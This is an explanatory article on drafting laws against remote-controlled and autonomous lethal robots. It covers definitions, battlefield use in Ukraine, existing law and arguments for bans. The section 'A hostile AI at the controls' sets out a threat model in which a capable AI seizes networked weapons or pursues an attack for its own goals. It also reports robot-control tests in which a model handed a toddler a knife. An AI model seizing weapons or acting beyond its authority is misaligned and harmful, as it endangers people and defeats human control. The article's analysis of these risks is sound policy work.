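# Laws against remote-controlled and autonomous lethal robots: how they are drafted and why few pass

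## The machines and the law that already applies to them

An armed robot is a mobile machine that carries a weapon and operates away from its user. Some are teleoperated, meaning that a person steers the machine and fires its weapon over a radio, satellite or cable link. Others are autonomous, meaning that once someone has switched the weapon on, software selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armies have had teleoperated weapons for more than a century, but autonomous ones have drawn far more attention from lawmakers. Since about 2012, campaigners, legislators and diplomats have proposed bans on autonomous weapons in national parliaments and at the United Nations. Most of these proposals do not cover teleoperated weapons. A smaller set, including bills and city ordinances, would restrict both kinds. Few proposals of either sort have become law.

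### One attack, three ways

A small drone carrying an explosive charge is a teleoperated weapon if a soldier flies it by hand all the way to its target. Suppose she steers one into an army truck a few kilometres behind a front line, watching through video goggles. She can see the truck as the drone approaches, and can turn away in the last seconds if it proves to be an ambulance.

In another case, a soldier finds a truck on her screen and marks it as the target. Jamming cuts the radio link a few hundred metres from the truck, and the weapon's onboard software steers it the rest of the way by keeping the truck in the middle of the camera image. Engineers call this terminal guidance. The weapon is semi-autonomous because a person chose the target and software carried out the attack.

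In other cases, nobody marks a specific target. The crew loads a route and a category of target, such as "military trucks", and launches a drone that has no link back to them. Its software compares the camera image with what it learned in training, selects a truck and steers the drone into a dive. This drone is an autonomous weapon, and the crew may never learn which truck it hit.

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a US Department of Defense policy directive for American forces, contains much-quoted definitions of the last two kinds. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Terminal guidance counts as semi-autonomous, and so do "fire and forget" missiles that home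 in on a target after launch. A specific group means, for example, a certain formation of enemy tanks rather than any tank of a given model, so the crew who loaded "military trucks" had not selected a target in this sense. Other governments and campaigners use different definitions, and according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the term "autonomous weapons" still has no settled meaning.

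A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack until she decides it should. She is "on the loop" if the weapon can attack by itself while she watches and can stop it. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has protected US warships from incoming missiles for more than forty years, can work this way because a sailor would be too slow to approve each burst. The Department of Defense calls such weapons operator-supervised and classes them as autonomous. People are "out of the loop" if nobody is watching or nobody could step in.

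These phrases are useful but imprecise. The soldier who marked the truck was in the loop when she marked it, but once the jamming started she could not have called the drone back. The phrases are also not terms of American policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank commentary on the directive's previous version, explained that the Pentagon neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", a phrase that appeared nowhere in its policy. The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require anyone to approve each attack.

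### From wire-steered torpedoes to armed ground robots

Remote steering is older than the aeroplane. In 1877 Louis Brennan patented a torpedo that trailed two wires back to the shore. A steam engine on land hauled in the wires, which turned the propellers, and the operator steered by pulling one wire faster than the other. Britain later installed the torpedo at coastal forts. In 1898 Nikola Tesla steered a model boat by radio in front of a crowd in New York.

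The Soviet army built radio-controlled "teletanks" in the 1930s. These light tanks had machine guns or flamethrowers, and a crew drove them from a second tank that followed behind. The army used them against Finland in the winter of 1939–40. From 1942 German soldiers used the Goliath, a knee-high tracked vehicle carrying 60 kilograms or more of explosive. The operator drove it up to a tank or bunker with a joystick and set it off. The controls worked through a cable several hundred metres long, and cutting the cable stopped the machine.

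The operators of all these machines stayed near the fight, but the crew of the American Predator, an aircraft that first flew in 1994, could fly it by satellite from another continent. It began as an unarmed spy plane. In 2001 the United States fitted it with missiles and used it to strike targets in Afghanistan, and remotely piloted aircraft became what most people think of when they hear the word "drone".

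The war in Ukraine has made remote attack cheap. The typical weapon is now a first-person-view drone, a small aircraft whose pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. It often costs a few hundred dollars. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said drones carry out 95% of battlefield strikes. Fedorov was well placed to know, but he was advocating an "Army of Robots" at the time.

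Radio links are easy to jam, and armies have found two ways round the problem. One is to control the drone through a cable, as with the Goliath. Fibre-optic drones unspool a thin glass thread behind them, which leaves no radio signal to jam. They make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026) in *20% to 70%*. The other is terminal guidance. Many newer systems can hold on to a target under jamming, according to the Associated Press in NDTV's *Ukraine Bets on Battlefield AI as the Race for Weapons Autonomy Intensifies*. This matters to anyone drafting a law, because an army can respond to jamming with either more autonomy or longer cables.

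Ukraine has followed its drones with ground robots, which carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. In April, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy put the total for the previous three months at 22,000. Both figures come from the Ukrainian side and include supply runs and the evacuation of wounded soldiers as well as combat.

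Some attacks use no infantry. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how a five-man Russian squad hid in a few buildings north of Dobropillya, in eastern Ukraine. Operators killed them with three aerial drones and two ground vehicles armed with heavy machine guns. No Ukrainian soldier was nearby, but people controlled all five machines remotely throughout the attack. A similar attack failed when Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots at Russian lines without any soldiers and Russian drones defeated them, as *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reported in November.

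### Who chooses the targets now

People still direct most of the armed drones and robots in use. Nobody has published a count, so this judgment rests on reporting, nearly all of it about Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that, as of early June 2025, neither Russia nor Ukraine had used drones that run on artificial intelligence (AI) at scale. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, reported that by August 2026 both were using machine vision widely, but only for the last stage of an attack, after an operator had picked the target. A month later, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that a battlefield dominated by fully autonomous drones had not yet arrived, though she thought one with hundreds or thousands of them was plausible within a few years.

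The best documented exception is a Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, in which a drone exploded near a gas station and killed three civilians. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the drone toward that station, and software chose the final target on the approach. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a building and exploded short of them.

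The evidence that the drones were autonomous comes mainly from their wreckage. Ukrainian investigators found no antennas on them, and the group of about six that flew that day sent out no radio signals. The wreckage contained a small commercial computer made by Nvidia, with unencrypted code that showed which kinds of object the software would attack. The investigators belong to one side of the war, but the physical evidence is hard to explain if a pilot was flying the drones.

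It is less clear whether "fully autonomous" is the right label for the strike, which killed three people. If the gas station was the target, a person chose it and the software only picked the point to hit, which looks semi-autonomous under the American definition. If the propane tank was the target, the person supplied only a place and a category. A law that depends on who "selects the target" would have to settle which of the two counts as the target.

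The evidence in other cases is weaker. A panel of UN experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before, but left it unclear whether software or an operator had chosen the targets. In June 2026 someone in Ukraine's defence industry told *New Scientist* that ten drones with no human oversight had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. The claim remains unproven. On December 2, 2026, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that have an autonomous guidance system. Kryzhanivska (2026) noted in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. However, autonomous guidance can also mean only that a drone navigates without satellites.

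Both armies maintain that a human commander still makes the decision. Marina Miron, who studies military AI at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that it was "impossible to find out" whether this is true, and that commanders under time pressure often do as the software suggests. Her remarks also appear in the Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026). For now, people do direct most armed robots in the sense that a person usually picks the target, but it is unclear how much thought goes into that choice.

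### The law that binds them already

No treaty bans teleoperated or autonomous weapons as such, but existing law applies to the people who use them.

In war, these machines are subject to international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian property, and may aim only at the former. They may not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, such as checking what the target is and calling off the attack if it turns out to be civilian. A pilot flying a drone from another continent has the same duties as one in a cockpit, and can stand trial for the same war crimes.

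The kind of machine matters when a targeted truck turns out to be an ambulance. A soldier flying the drone by hand must turn away, and she can. With terminal guidance, she may be unable to do so during the last few hundred metres. The crew who launched an autonomous drone had to do all their checking beforehand, for every truck it might meet. Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can do that well enough outside a few simple settings, such as a stretch of open sea, and much of the argument for new law starts with this question.

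Humanitarian law also applies to weapons before anyone uses them. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state to review any new weapon it develops or acquires and determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also requires three senior officials to approve many of these weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this extra approval.

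Reviews are a limited check. Each government examines its own weapons, only a minority have disclosed that they do so, and hardly any publish the results. Reviews are also harder for autonomous weapons than for remote-controlled ones. If an army mounts a lawful machine gun on a remote-controlled vehicle, its lawyers have little new to examine. With an autonomous weapon, they have to judge how software will behave in places where nobody has tested it.

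Police operate under stricter rules than soldiers. Outside armed conflict, human rights law governs killing by officials, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, forbids them to take life arbitrarily. UN principles adopted in 1990 allow officers to use firearms with intent to kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. A soldier may lawfully kill a sleeping enemy fighter, but an officer who killed a sleeping suspect would be committing a crime, whether with a pistol or a robot.

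Ordinary criminal law applies to everyone else. A man who kills his neighbour with a homemade gun robot has committed murder, just as if he had held the gun. Firearms law determines whether he could legally own the weapon, and explosives and aviation rules may cover other parts of the device. In many places, though, no offence covers building or keeping the armed robot itself, so the police may have nothing to charge the owner with until he uses it.

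Among the treaties that ban particular weapons, the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines offers a precedent. It covers mines set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, but not similar charges that a soldier detonates by remote control on seeing someone approach. Most proposals on armed robots, including those that governments have discussed in Geneva for more than a decade, also distinguish weapons by whether an operator triggers them.

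A new law can bind civilians, police, armed forces or countries. A legislature can bind civilians with an ordinary criminal statute. Police answer to city councils and state legislatures as well as to national law, so a city can forbid its officers to arm a robot. Armed forces follow their country's defence legislation and internal directives. In the United States, new legislation of this kind is usually an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence policy law. Countries can bind one another only by agreement, normally a treaty, and a treaty does not bind a country that declines to join.

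## Deciding what harm the law should prevent

Whether a law on armed robots should cover teleoperated weapons as well as autonomous ones depends on the harm the drafter wants to prevent. The objection to software choosing whom to kill does not apply to a drone that a soldier flies by hand. But people who fear that governments go to war more readily when their own soldiers are safe should worry about both kinds of weapon. Campaigners often use these arguments together, although they lead to different laws.

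### Software that decides to kill

The moral argument against letting software decide whether to kill someone is that taking a life is acceptable only if a person has judged that there is good reason to do it. Software can classify what a camera records, but it cannot make that judgment or be held responsible for it afterwards.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who joined the campaign for a ban in 2013, recalls in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022) that he first proposed a rule for his own profession against designing algorithms that can decide to kill humans. He compares an autonomous weapon with a chess program. The programmer writes the program but does not choose its moves, and within a few turns the game reaches positions nobody has seen before. An autonomous weapon likewise picks its target based on what its camera records, which the person who launched it could not have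 known.

This argument does not apply to teleoperated weapons. Russell expressly excludes drones that people pilot remotely, as well as antimissile systems, whose targets are not human.

Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, disputed the argument in a 2017 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that soldiers do not deliberate about each killing either. They memorise rules of engagement, which he calls an algorithm, and often fire at positions rather than at individuals. In an artillery strike, an observer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for danger to civilians and friendly troops, and a gun crew shoots. No single person considers whether the killing is right. If innocent people die, a commander is often blamed for faulty procedures, and Bogosian thinks an engineer could be blamed in the same way.

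He is right that the moral argument relies on too generous a view of soldiers. But the artillery strike in his example involves several people, any of whom might notice that something is wrong and stop it. Nobody can do that after the launch of an autonomous weapon that has no communication link to its operators. His reply is more convincing when applied to a teleoperator who shoots at whatever the screen highlights, since she may exercise no more judgment than the gun crew.

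Russell doubted that morality alone would persuade the governments that matter most, so at the Geneva talks in 2015 he appealed to their self-interest. A drone smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, could kill a person at close range, and a shipping container could hold a million of them. A few people could launch them all at once because nobody has to supervise each one. Small autonomous weapons would therefore become cheap weapons of mass destruction, which no government should want its enemies to have.

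Russell called the scenario speculative, and it depends on autonomy. A thousand pilots, each flying a new drone every ten minutes, would take about a week without rest to fly a million drones, and all of them would have to be willing to do it. In the comments under Bogosian's essay, one reader objected that a bullet costing a quarter of a dollar can already kill someone. Another answered that the main cost of killing someone with a bullet is labour. Autonomy removes that cost, while teleoperation still needs most of the labour but lets people do it from somewhere safer.

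### War without soldiers at risk

Governments hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers will die and voters will blame them for it. Armed robots reduce those deaths. If nothing else changes, governments that have armed robots will start more wars.

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) considers the effects of autonomous weapons in two kinds of conflict. When a strong country attacks a weak one, fewer of its soldiers die, so its public has less reason to protest. The weaker side, unable to kill soldiers on the battlefield, may turn to terrorism or assassination instead. When the two sides are equally strong, leaders may risk small clashes that then grow into larger wars. Improving the software cannot solve the problem, because these effects grow stronger as the weapons get better,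 even if the weapons kill fewer civilians than soldiers would.

This reasoning applies whether a person or a machine picks the target, because a pilot on another continent is as safe as the crew of an autonomous drone. The paper is mainly about autonomous weapons, but its remedy also addresses remote fighting. It asks states not to send autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence on the battlefield, and it prefers teams of people and machines to both remote and fully autonomous fighting. The paper also says that strong rules on keeping a human in the loop would help a great deal. This is hard to square with the rest of its argument, since that human may be thousands of kilometres from the fighting.

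American practice gives the argument some support. In 2011 the Obama administration maintained that its air campaign in Libya, which used armed drones as well as piloted aircraft, did not amount to "hostilities" that needed approval from Congress. One of its reasons was that American forces faced little risk of casualties.

The obvious reply is that it is good if fewer soldiers die. Bogosian pointed out that objecting to robots because they protect soldiers would also justify banning body armour and medics. Remote crews may also fire more carefully, because they don't have to shoot quickly as soldiers under attack do. An operator in a safe room can wait for a better view, though one with a queue of targets may not.

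Bogosian also tried to calculate when deaths from the extra wars would outnumber the lives saved. Assuming that half of all war deaths are civilian, he found that robots would raise total deaths only if governments counted the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines as more than a third of the whole cost of war. He thought total deaths could either rise or fall.

Whether robots would reduce total deaths depends heavily on the kind of war. Suppose civilians make up half the dead and each army a quarter. If both armies replace their soldiers with machines, each war kills half as many people, and the number of wars would have to more than double for total deaths to rise. If only one army does so, each war kills three quarters as many, and a third more wars would cancel the gain. In a very unequal war, the invader might suffer only 2% of the deaths, so if it alone replaced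 its soldiers, about 2% more such wars would cancel the gain. This agrees with Bogosian's view that robots would do more good in wars of national security and more harm in foreign interventions.

Bogosian was less worried about small clashes growing into wars. He argued that a country can accept payment for a lost machine but not for dead soldiers. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The episode supports Bogosian's argument, although Iran might not have fired on a crewed aircraft.

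For a drafter, the most important objection is that a ban on autonomous weapons would not prevent this harm, because governments that wanted to protect their soldiers would use remote control instead. Bogosian dropped the argument for this reason, but someone who finds it convincing should instead want the law to cover remote-controlled weapons too.

### Soldiers who can refuse

In a 2013 TED talk, the novelist Daniel Suarez warned that robots able to kill without a human decision would let a few people gather enormous power, and he called for laws against making them. *Near-Term Risk* (2013), a post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, summarised the talk and added that an army of robots, which will not refuse orders, removes one of the checks on tyranny. Without robots, a would-be dictator needs many people to use force against their fellow citizens, and some of them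 will refuse.

Such refusals do happen. In August 1991 Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

Suarez aimed only at autonomous weapons. A teleoperated force still has operators, and they can refuse. How much of a check they provide depends on how many people the force needs. One commenter on the post reported that an F-16, a fighter with a pilot on board, needs 100 support personnel, a Predator 168, and its larger successor, the Reaper, 180. By those figures, a hundred Reapers would need roughly 18,000 people, and a dictator would have to keep most of them at work.

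Another commenter objected that drones stay in the air much longer. An F-16 can fly for three or four hours, whereas a drone's mission may last twelve or more. If the Reaper flies for twelve hours and the F-16 for four, the Reaper needs 15 people per hour of flight, 60% of the F-16's 25. The same commenter thought the gap in flying time might be more than sixfold, in which case the Reaper would need less than a third as many people per hour as the F-16. On these figures, a remotely piloted air force needs fewer willing staff than a crewed one for the same flying time. Hours in the air are a poor measure of the power to control a city, but the need for willing staff clearly remains a check on that power.

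The post's author had tried a different estimate. Building a robot army might take as many programmers as Microsoft then employed (97,811) and as many engineers and factory workers as Boeing (171,700). That is 0.22% of the 120 million Americans fit for military service, or 0.44% after doubling the figure to allow for maintenance and logistics, so a tyrant would need to find about one person in 200. A critic answered that the armed forces number only a few million and that 5% would be a much better estimate. The estimate also counts the wrong people. As another commenter observed, a country would build its robots in the ordinary way, for its own defence, and someone could later take control of them without needing the consent of the people who built them.

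The critic also made a more important point, that both kinds of weapon depend on people. Even a robot that chooses its own targets needs somebody to fuel it, load it and send it in the right direction. A pilot and a sensor operator control a Reaper at any one time. If software replaced them, the dictator would still depend on most of the other 178 people. But the pilot and sensor operator are the ones who can see that the target is a crowd of protesters, while a mechanic may not know where the aircraft is going.

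Teleoperation also weakens the check in ways that don't show up in the number of people needed. A regime can choose operators for their loyalty, put them all in one guarded building and have them work against any city in the country. It can also replace them with software. One commenter suggested building a large number of non-autonomous drones and upgrading the software at the last minute. Since then, many drones have gained terminal guidance, which provides some of the necessary software. A law meant to prevent coups would therefore achieve little if it banned autonomous robots but let a government keep an unlimited number of teleoperated ones.

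*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a leader would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials if AI systems could do their work. Among other safeguards, it proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. A legislature could apply the same limit to teleoperated robots by dividing them among separate commands.

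Some replies on LessWrong discussed how soldiers behave. One commenter cited Order Police Battalion 101, a German unit that massacred Jews in occupied Poland, and said that 97% of its men had been willing to kill civilians. Another thought soldiers would be slower to treat their own countrymen as the enemy. Soldiers also commit atrocities that nobody ordered, including torture and rape, and a robot would not. A robot's owners could record every order it received, so one participant wanted accountable drone warfare instead of a ban. Such records are useful to a court after a dictator has fallen, but would not stop him from taking power.

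### A hostile AI at the controls

An essay in the newsletter AI Horizon, *If you are worried about dangerous AI you should be in favour*, makes the most direct case for covering both kinds. Its reasoning has four steps:

1. Within a decade, AI systems may exist that plan, learn and break into computers better than people do. The author does not think this very likely, only possible.
2. Such a system might want to attack something, either because a malicious person told it to or because the attack would help it reach some other goal.
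3. If it could break into military computers, it could take over remote-controlled weapons just as well as autonomous ones.
4. If only people on the spot could fire a weapon, the attack would be much harder. A human pilot would probably not bomb her own seat of government, even on plausible orders.

For AI safety, the author concludes, the two kinds of weapon are equivalent, and a treaty should ban both.

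Later evidence supports the claim about hacking. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. The programmer Simon Willison noted that it scored 42.4% on another such test, ExploitGym, so it still fails many tasks. Neither score is direct evidence about military control links, which are harder to reach than most software.

Military links have not always been secure, though. By 2009 militants in Iraq had used cheap software to record video from Predator drones, because the US military had left the video signal unencrypted. They could not steer the aircraft. Encryption and digital signatures prevent such interception and stop strangers from sending commands by radio, but they prove only that a command came from a device holding the right key. If an intruder takes over the operator's console, its commands will still be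 signed with that key, and nothing in the signal shows whether a person or a program sent them.

An AI would also have to be able to operate the weapon. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in November 2026, tested language models on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated humanoid. Each model practiced each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Most failures involved handling objects. The models got a total of five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and none put any laundry in the washing machine. But every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, and steering a vehicle with a gun on it is more like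 navigation than like handling objects.

How well a language model can operate a robot depends heavily on the controls it is given. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) found in *Claude plays robotics* that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves. With a robot arm, they finished at most 5.5% of tasks this way. They did much better when they sent simple commands such as "forward" and "turn" to separate software that kept a four-legged robot on its feet. The best model scored 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tests. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) have since tried similar controls on a real machine. In *HomeBody*, GPT Astra used a library of ready-made skills to guide a humanoid around a kitchen it had never seen and tidy it.

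Makers of teleoperated weapons already design them to stay upright or in the air on their own, so the operator only has to steer and fire. This would also make the weapons easier for an AI to operate if it got hold of the controls.

Speed is still an obstacle. Berman and colleagues paused their simulation while the models computed, because balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second and the models produced fewer than one. A model that slow could not directly steer a small drone into a moving truck, but it could drive a ground robot down a road, or mark a target and leave the final approach to terminal guidance.

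An AI with access to a robot can do harm without being hostile. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about the situations, but much less well when they controlled a simulated robot, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the results don't measure how often such failures would happen in everyday use. Still, a model's good conduct in conversation is weak evidence that it would be safe with a weapon.

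The essay is therefore right that remote control offers little protection against a capable AI, but remote-controlled and autonomous weapons are not quite "equivalent". A remote-controlled weapon may be more exposed because it has to stay reachable the whole time. An intruder could tamper with an autonomous drone's software before launch, but if the drone has no link back, there is nothing to take over in flight. Exposure also depends on the type of link. An intruder could in principle reach a radio-controlled drone from outside, but to steer one on a fibre-optic cable it would need the cable or the operator's console.

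The danger also depends on how many weapons are loaded and ready to use. Soldiers usually fit the battery and explosive to a small attack drone by hand shortly before launch. An AI could not use a thousand such drones stored in crates, or an unfuelled Reaper. This is a reason to prefer the AI Horizon essay's fallback to its treaty. If a ban proves unrealistic, the essay recommends that armies keep few remote-controlled weapons, require people to arm them by hand, and make remote operation harder the more destructive the weapon is. It says nuclear weapons should never be remote-controlled. An army could adopt most of this without giving up its drones.

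Bogosian answered this argument too, writing that a superintelligent AI could also manipulate people, use biotechnology or build its own robots, so taking away one tool would hardly matter. He added that armies protect their equipment better than civilians do, and that hackers could already cause many deaths by changing the coordinates in a guided bomb. His point about other tools is strong for an AI that can do all those things, but much weaker for a less capable system or a criminal using one, since a loaded weapon on a network might be their easiest way to cause harm.

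Bogosian also suggested that a machine able to reason as well as a soldier would be just as suspicious of strange orders. If so, teleoperated weapons would be more dangerous than autonomous ones, since they have no judgment of their own and do whatever the operator commands. Nobody has built an autonomous weapon with that sort of judgment, and the toddler experiment suggests that doing so will be hard.

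### Whether to ban anything

Bogosian opposed any ban on autonomous weapons. Besides answering the arguments for a ban, he claimed that armies would have to test their AI under scrutiny from ethics panels and international watchdogs, and that the safety standards they developed could spread to civilian systems. Current practice offers little support for this hope, because hardly any government publishes the results of its weapons reviews. Bogosian disclosed that he had just started work on a research proposal for the Army Research Office.

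He wrote that arms control agreements seem to work only when the weapons are not vital to national security, a point that is harder to dismiss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong, wrote there, "When killer robots are outlawed, only rogue nations will have massive drone armies." Another commenter replied that if the major powers gave up autonomous drones, their semi-autonomous ones would probably still be a match for a smaller state, such as Iran, that kept autonomous drones.

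That reply works only if remotely controlled weapons stay legal. This is the best practical reason for leaving them out of a ban, because governments can accept giving up autonomy if they keep something nearly as good. The reply is less convincing than it was in 2013 because jamming in Ukraine has disrupted the radio links between operators and their weapons, although fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed, have partly solved that problem.

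Many supporters of a treaty want to ban only some autonomous weapons, which they classify by target. They worry most about weapons that attack people, because these could be small, cheap and numerous enough for mass killing, and because a user could program them to hunt members of one ethnic group. Weapons that attack crewed vehicles and military buildings are more likely to hit lawful targets. Weapons that attack other machines, such as the guns that protect ships from missiles, are mostly uncontroversial, although very effective missile defences could upset nuclear deterrence.

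Russell describes a compromise of this kind from a 2019 meeting of supporters and opponents in Boston. It would set a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons, modeled on the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Large powers could keep their autonomous submarines and tanks, but swarms of tiny weapons would be illegal. Russell thought this better than nothing, but feared that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill and that manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller weapons.

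A drafter who accepts the moral argument, or who mainly fears mass killing by a few people, can leave teleoperated weapons out of the law. The other purposes require at least some rules for these weapons.

| Harm to prevent | Autonomous weapons | Teleoperated weapons | What the law would restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software deciding to kill people | Covered, except those aimed only at machines | Not covered | Letting software select human targets |
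| Mass killing by a few people | Small, cheap ones that attack people | Hardly at all, since each needs a pilot | Size, payload and numbers |
| Wars that cost the attacker no soldiers | Covered | Covered | Combat without soldiers present |
| A coup by an obedient force | Covered | Large fleets, especially if new software could replace the operators | How many armed robots one person commands |
| Seizure by a hostile AI | Covered, mainly against tampering before launch | Covered if loaded and reachable over a network | Remote arming and the number of weapons kept ready |

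## Writing the definition

A drafter who has decided which harm to prevent must next describe the machines that cause it, and a few words can add or remove whole classes of weapon. Six texts, some law and some only proposals, define these machines very differently. The Geneva talks and the US Department of Defense define a weapon by what its software does. The definitions in Massachusetts and Connecticut bills depend on the distance between the machine and its operator. A federal ban covers only aircraft, and a New York City bill covers almost any machine that senses its surroundings and acts.

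### What the software does

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On September 4, 2026 its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons adopted a description of them. The final wording, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines, has four parts. In order, they are:

1. "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The camera, the computer and the explosive need not be in the same machine.
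2. "that is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The system must be able to do all three.
3. "in a way that results in loss of life". A robot that could only stun people is not included.
4. "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This leaves out a drone that a pilot steers and fires.

The "and" in the second part narrows the definition, because a machine must have all three abilities to be covered. In 2019 the experts had written "identification, selection or engagement", which would cover a machine with any one of them. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) traces the word "identify" through later drafts. The experts dropped it in May 2025, reasoning that selecting a target includes identifying it, but had restored it by December. The word has had at least five meanings in the talks, from detecting that something is there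 to judging that it is a lawful target. This creates a possible loophole, because an army could argue that its soldiers did the identifying when they loaded a list of vehicle types, so the weapon did only two of the three things.

The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), added that a weapon still meets the definition if a person sets the parameters of its targets. Some delegations then worried that the definition would cover homing missiles, which armies have used for decades. A second sentence, added in March 2026, excludes systems when the people responsible for the attack have determined the specific target or group of targets.

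Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, explained the difference shortly before delegates adopted the text without a vote. According to a United Nations transcript, a specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. If they supply only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system is an autonomous weapon. On this reading, the crew who loaded "military trucks" launched an autonomous weapon, but the soldier who marked a truck on her screen did not. The International Committee of the Red Cross had called the July draft of the description "workable and principled" in a working paper (ICRC, 2026) and urged delegates not to narrow it.

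The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction, but it defines autonomous weapons by ability and semi-autonomous ones by purpose. An autonomous weapon "can" select and engage targets alone, while a semi-autonomous one "is intended to" attack only what an operator has selected. A drone that can choose its own targets, but that an army means to use only on targets people have picked, fits both definitions. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack.

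### Where the operator is

The Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (H.5444, 2026) defines a "robotic device" without regard to who chooses the target. The device must work "at a distance from its operator or supervisor" and be capable of "locomotion, navigation, movement or flight". It may act on commands, on sensor data "or a combination of both". The definition covers the whole flight of a drone that a person steers for ten kilometres and software steers for the last 300 metres, so a jury would not have to decide whether the person or the software was in control.

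A 2016 Connecticut bill, which did not become law, would have forbidden people to use software or other technology, including a drone, that lets someone who is "not physically present" control a deadly weapon. It also covered explosives and tear gas. Because the definition depended on the operator's absence, the device did not have to move or be a robot in any ordinary sense.

Neither text gives a minimum distance. This matters less in Massachusetts, where an operator two metres from the machine is arguably still "at a distance" from it. In Connecticut it could decide a case, because a man who walks ten metres behind his armed robot dog can use the defence that he is present at the scene, although he is not holding the gun. The Connecticut wording also requires that a person control the weapon, so it probably does not cover autonomous weapons.

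### What the machine is

Congress banned armed civilian drones in 2018. The law, reproduced on Rupprecht Law, an aviation lawyer's website, forbids anyone to operate an unmanned aircraft "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It does not cover robots on the ground.

Congress borrowed its definition of "dangerous weapon" from an older statute against carrying weapons into federal buildings. The term includes any device, material or substance that someone uses to kill or badly injure a person, or that is "readily capable of" doing so. It excludes pocket knives with blades shorter than two and a half inches, an exception better suited to people entering federal buildings than to drones.

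New York City's Int. 2240-A, a 2021 bill about the police, has the broadest definition of a robot. Wood (2021), in *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*, quotes it as "an artificial object or system that senses, processes and acts", even slightly, under the control of either computers or a remote operator. A modern lift would probably qualify. The breadth does little harm because the bill restricts only what the police may do with a robot. They may not use an armed robot, or use any robot in a way "substantially likely to cause death or serious physical injury".

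The rule on unarmed robots would apply to cases like Dallas in 2016, when police put a pound of explosive on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a gunman. The robot wasn't built as a weapon, so a definition based only on design would have excluded it.

### Seven machines

The table shows how each definition applies to seven machines, leaving aside who owns them and any exemptions. The directive's column shows whether each machine is an autonomous weapon under that directive. The sentry gun stands on a fixed post and has a camera. The bomb robot carries only a disrupter, a tube that fires a jet of water to break a bomb apart.

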